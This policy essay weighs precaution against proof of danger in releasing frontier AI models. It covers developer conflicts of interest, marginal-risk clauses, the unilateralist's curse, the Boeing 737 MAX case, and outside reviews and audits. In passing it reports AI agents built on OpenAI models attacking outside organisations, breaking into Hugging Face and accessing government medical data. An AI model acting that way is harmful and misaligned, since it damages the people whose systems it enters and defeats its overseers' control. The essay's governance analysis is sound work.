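Unlike a catastrophe, a restriction on a model is usually reversible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". By the time the evidence is conclusive, someone may already have used the model in an attack or stolen a copy that the developer cannot recall.

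A rule that requires proof of safety also gives developers a reason to test well. Suppose the developer in the invented case used only 25 tasks instead of 100. The result would be less certain, so proving danger would take a score of at least 18 out of 25. A dangerous model able to solve 60% of the tasks would reach that score only 15% of the time, whereas it would reach the 60 out of 100 needed on the long test 54% of the time. If the developer had to prove safety instead, using the short test would lower a safe model's chance of passing. A safe model able to solve 40% of the tasks would pass the long test 54% of the time but the short one only 15% of the time.

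The argument for making developers prove that their models are safe is strong because developers control most of the testing. A company that has to prove its model safe will want more tasks, better tools and more time for outside testers. If others have to prove that the model is dangerous, the company can gain from less thorough testing, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

### The case against it

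Precaution prevents useful work, including work that makes people safer. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt long-running agent tasks and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. Even a monitor that wrongly stops only one harmless step in 1,000 has about a 39% chance of interrupting a task of 500 steps.

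Delay also harms the company. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Precaution may even increase the total risk if a careful developer's customers move to a less careful one. That depends on how many move and how much worse the competitor's safeguards are, so a company should not assume precaution will increase the risk just because it is behind.

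Precaution can also make a threshold finding tell people little. If 10 of every 100 models are dangerous and the developer treats a model as dangerous whenever any of the five reviewers flags it, it will treat about 70 of the 100 that way. Only 14% of those will be dangerous, barely more than the 10% among all models, so customers and governments would learn very little from hearing that a model had been treated as crossing the threshold. Under majority voting, the developer would treat only about 14 models as dangerous, and 62% of them would be.

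Anthropic found that acting on its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. A government is unlikely to impose costly rules on every developer just because one company says it cannot rule out danger. Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to take a real alarm less seriously.

Developers can avoid most of this problem by announcing doubt and danger as separate findings, as OpenAI did with Astra. "Not ruled out" could trigger temporary security measures and further tests, while "reached" would mean that the evidence had convinced the developer of the danger. A "not ruled out" finding should expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, unless the developer explains why it still cannot decide. Otherwise temporary precautions can become permanent without anyone justifying them.

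### Evidence that would favour each default

The most useful evidence would be the share of doubtful models that later turn out to be dangerous. If one in ten is dangerous, holding them all back is worthwhile when a false pass is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Developers have published too few resolved cases to estimate this share. Astra turned out to be above its threshold, but when Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4, it had not determined whether that model was above its own threshold. Even if developers resolved 20 cases and found no dangerous model, the true share could be as high as 14%, so they would need many more cases to justify dropping precaution for catastrophic risks.

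Precaution is also easier to justify if the restrictions are narrow, rarely interrupt legitimate users and give testers time to reach an answer. It is harder to justify if months of further testing leave the doubt unchanged, or if similar models are already widely available and the restrictions do little to reduce the danger. Developers could provide evidence on much of this by publishing how often their safeguards block harmless requests and how long each inconclusive finding remains unresolved.

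Requiring proof of danger before failing a model would be best justified if the test rarely missed danger. Developers could check this by training models to have a dangerous ability, keeping them secure, and seeing whether testers can find the ability without being told which models have it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous and that a test clears 80% of safe ones. If the test catches 70% of dangerous models, a model it clears still has a 4% chance of being dangerous. If it catches 95%, that chance falls to about 0.7%. Even 0.7% would be too high for a harm more than about 140 times as bad as a false alarm. For the worst outcomes, a developer would therefore need a better test, or a second, independent one, before it could safely treat a lack of evidence as a pass.

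## Can the decision rest with a party that gains from a pass?

The company that builds a frontier model usually makes the safety findings and the release decision itself, and a pass brings it revenue, customers and investment. If it pays for a better test, the results may stop it from selling the model. Critics want someone else to decide, but developers answer that nobody else could do it as well.

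### What developers bring to the decision

Developers know their models best. Their staff watch a model throughout training, compare it with versions that outsiders never see, and build the tools that draw out its abilities. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. Developers can also act fastest, and they take the blame for a disaster, which gives them a reason to avoid one.

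Developers sometimes give up money for safety. When Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic, Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, which thezvi summarises. It includes delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Calvin's list includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". On that view, losing the lead reduces safety, so a commercial reason to release a model is also a safety reason.

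These arguments give developers a weaker case than they want for approving their own releases. Knowing the model best is a reason for the developer to supply the evidence, and being able to act fastest is a reason to let it stop a release, but neither is a reason to let it approve a release alone. Taking the blame would be a better reason if the developer also suffered most of the harm.

### Honest but too lenient

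A conflict of interest can distort a decision even when everyone involved is honest. If a false pass is 99 times as bad for society as a false alarm, a decision-maker should hold back any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. But a developer might bear all the harm from a false alarm and only a tenth of the harm from a false pass, because the rest would fall on other people. A false pass would then be only 9.9 times as bad for the developer, so it would release models with up to about a 9% chance of being dangerous.

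Competition widens the gap because a developer that holds back a safe model loses some customers to a rival, which hurts the developer much more than it hurts society. If a false alarm therefore harms the company twice as much as it harms society, the company's cutoff rises to about 17%, even if its estimate of the danger is perfectly accurate.

The safeguard finding involves the same conflict. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI pays for the extra computing, while much of the benefit goes to people who may never use its products.

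Fines and lawsuits can make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, but OpenAI's framework concerns damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, and a court cannot collect more than a company owns. The pressure to release may also grow, because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

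### The right refusal by the wrong party

Many of the critics agreed with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes it a useful test of their case. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not have been the one to make it.

Some of Jackson's reasons are specific to OpenAI. Its agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations, and it apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that the agents had accessed government medical data. But Jackson's main argument would apply even to a company with a perfect record, because good judgement at OpenAI does not restrain its competitors. Users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which Jackson considers to be trailing, have strong reasons to hurry.

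One refusal is weak evidence that OpenAI can resist commercial pressure, though its defenders can cite it. A company using the 17% cutoff would also refuse a model it thought 30% likely to be dangerous. The lenient and strict companies behave differently only with models they think are between 1% and 17% likely to be dangerous, and outsiders do not know how many of those OpenAI has released.

Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. Anthropic likewise writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that its safety recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate. The company and its critics therefore disagree mainly about what should happen until such a system exists.

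### When a rival releases first

Until then, both OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves to consider competitors' releases on the grounds of marginal risk. If attackers can already use a rival's poorly protected model, strict safeguards on a similar one may prevent little harm.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

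When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above "medium" risk. The clause still requires OpenAI to keep some safeguards, but if the rival had almost none, OpenAI could have very few and still have more than the rival.

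Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's release could therefore affect that judgement without any public acknowledgement. The threshold finding for help to novices in biology is less exposed to this influence, because OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that later releases can't change.

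The condition about overall risk works badly if several companies apply it in turn. If four developers each relax their safeguards enough to raise the total risk by 5%, each change may look too small to matter, but together they raise the total risk by 22%.

Anthropic relies more on who approves the decision. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must compare its abilities and protections with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its conclusion. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about competitors plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

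This is a better check than OpenAI's because it involves people who do not gain from a pass. Its weak point is the word "major", because the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. One of the two executives who want approval may therefore also decide whether they need it.

Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety measures, and to delay its own models until it does, but only if it has strong evidence that every rival with a similarly capable model has strong measures in place. One careless rival would release Anthropic from the promise, so if four rivals each had an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the promise would have only a 66% chance of applying. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

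### Five developers and one mistake

When several companies can release similar models, public safety depends heavily on the most lenient one. Suppose five developers each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. To bring that down to 10%, each developer would have to reduce its chance of a false pass to about 2%.

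Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group whose members all want the common good, and any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some error even when careful, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, whoever takes it has overestimated its value, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who does.

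They propose that members give less weight to their own estimates and more to the group's, by discussing the decision, deferring to a shared procedure, or treating the others' restraint as evidence. If the five developers' errors are independent and normally distributed, and each would release the model 10% of the time on its own estimate, then acting together on the average of their estimates would lead them to release it about 0.2% of the time.

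Real developers use similar tests and make similar mistakes, so both figures are exaggerated. If all five developers always made the same mistake, the chance of a dangerous release would be 10% instead of 41%, but averaging their estimates would not reduce it.

Marginal-risk clauses work against this remedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg would have a developer treat its rivals' caution as a reason to be cautious. Under a marginal-risk clause, one developer's false pass gives the other four a reason to relax, so a single error can spread to companies that had judged the danger correctly.

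The curse also applies to vetoes, because a useful action fails if any one of several parties wrongly blocks it. If regulators in three countries could each stop a model worldwide, and each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, they would block 49% of safe models. Governments that take over release decisions would therefore do better to share their evidence and decide jointly than to rule separately.

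### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have let manufacturers judge their own products for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of Boeing's employees to approve work on its behalf. Air travel became much safer during those decades. But two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

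During development, Boeing had made the MCAS software more powerful, raising the amount it could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know how far Boeing had extended the system, and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

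The most detailed inquiry is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee. It found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Regulators' guidance assumed a reaction within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not hear of it.

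Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required the training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they faced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

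A separate review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. But an expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an appropriate part of it.

The FAA's own decisions also raised concerns. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The House staff also found cases where FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

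Congress passed a law reforming the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and their managers face penalties for interfering with those employees. Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. An expert panel created under the law found in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference harder, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate. In 2019, the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and only let it resume some of this work in September 2025.

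Boeing worked under a regulator with clear legal power to refuse its aircraft, and US AI developers do not, which makes the comparison uncomfortable for them. The risk of blame did not deter Boeing enough, even though the crashes cost it about $20 billion. But much of the failure came from information not being shared, which suggests a fairly modest reform. Developers could be legally required to report alarming test results, and any later change that makes a tested model more capable, to someone outside the company who can delay the release.

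### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

Neither company's policy requires an outsider to approve a model. OpenAI commits to outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves out too much in its public version for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, although the trust can request a review at any time.

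The timing also limits what a reviewer can change. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

Reviewers must have expertise in testing models and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve their selection. They comment on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it did. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it followed its own procedures, but this check does not cover whether its decisions were right.

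Anthropic has commissioned several reviews that its policy did not strictly require. For a pilot in October 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

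Other reviews have been more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

Anthropic later gave METR far more access, and in November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that a well-informed outsider can disagree with the developer about whether a threshold has been crossed, and publish that finding. But the review appeared almost four months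 after the date it assessed, too late to affect what Anthropic did with those models in the summer.

### Who controls what reviewers publish

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

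| Level | What the reviewer can see | Who controls publication | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The reviewer, though Anthropic can redact passages | Not stated |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Much as at the second level | METR |

Reviewers at the second and third levels can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This is a sensible compromise because some of the evidence could help attackers or competitors, and readers at least learn of the disagreement.

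Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in the negotiations. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

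An earlier investigation suggests that a company can influence reviewers in much subtler ways than a veto. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by its findings. They had no right of access, and said that some of their judgement calls were shaped by the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

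### From reviews to audits

A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can support.

At the first level of audit, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they use more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at the organisation. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.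 They do not think the third and fourth are feasible yet, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they too have an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

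There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to pick and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment does not show which change mattered most. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring pollution, so repeat tests may catch fewer bad audits.

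Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Outside scrutiny will then no longer be voluntary, but an annual audit is much too slow to decide on individual releases. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Annual audits are better suited to checking whether a company tested its models properly, reported bad results and followed its own rules. Brundage and colleagues propose adding continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and letting audit findings expire once their assumptions no longer hold.

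Auditors should interview staff as well as check documents, as Boeing's survey suggests. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that David Robinson, the lead writer of the Astra system card, resigned from OpenAI and warned that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson argued that the problem was the companies' culture more than specific rules or laws. An auditor who read only the system card would not have learned that its lead writer held this view.

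### Auditors and regulators can fail too

Developers can fairly object that outsiders have interests of their own. An auditor may want its contract renewed, and a regulator may want a job in the industry or be reluctant to upset a company the government favors. The FAA's managers had no direct stake in sales of the Boeing 737 MAX, yet they deferred to Boeing.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) makes a similar criticism of government testing in the US. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation depends on voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Even METR, which Hatheway praises, receives computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes with their own computers and stable funding, so that none of them depends on a developer's goodwill.

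Expertise is the harder problem, because a regulator that cannot run a frontier model properly has to accept the developer's account of it. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry and that private companies own almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. Higher public salaries and shared computing facilities would help. Temporary posts for company staff would also help, but they bring conflicts of interest.

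Auditors also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee accounting firms after the energy company Enron collapsed. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of their work, as in the Gujarat experiment.

An outside auditor can be useful without being better than the developer. If the five developers each needed approval from a different auditor, and each auditor independently caught only half of the dangerous models its developer had wrongly passed, the chance of at least one dangerous release would fall from 41% to 23%. If the auditors always agreed with the developers, the chance would stay at 41%, and the public would trust the decisions more than it should.
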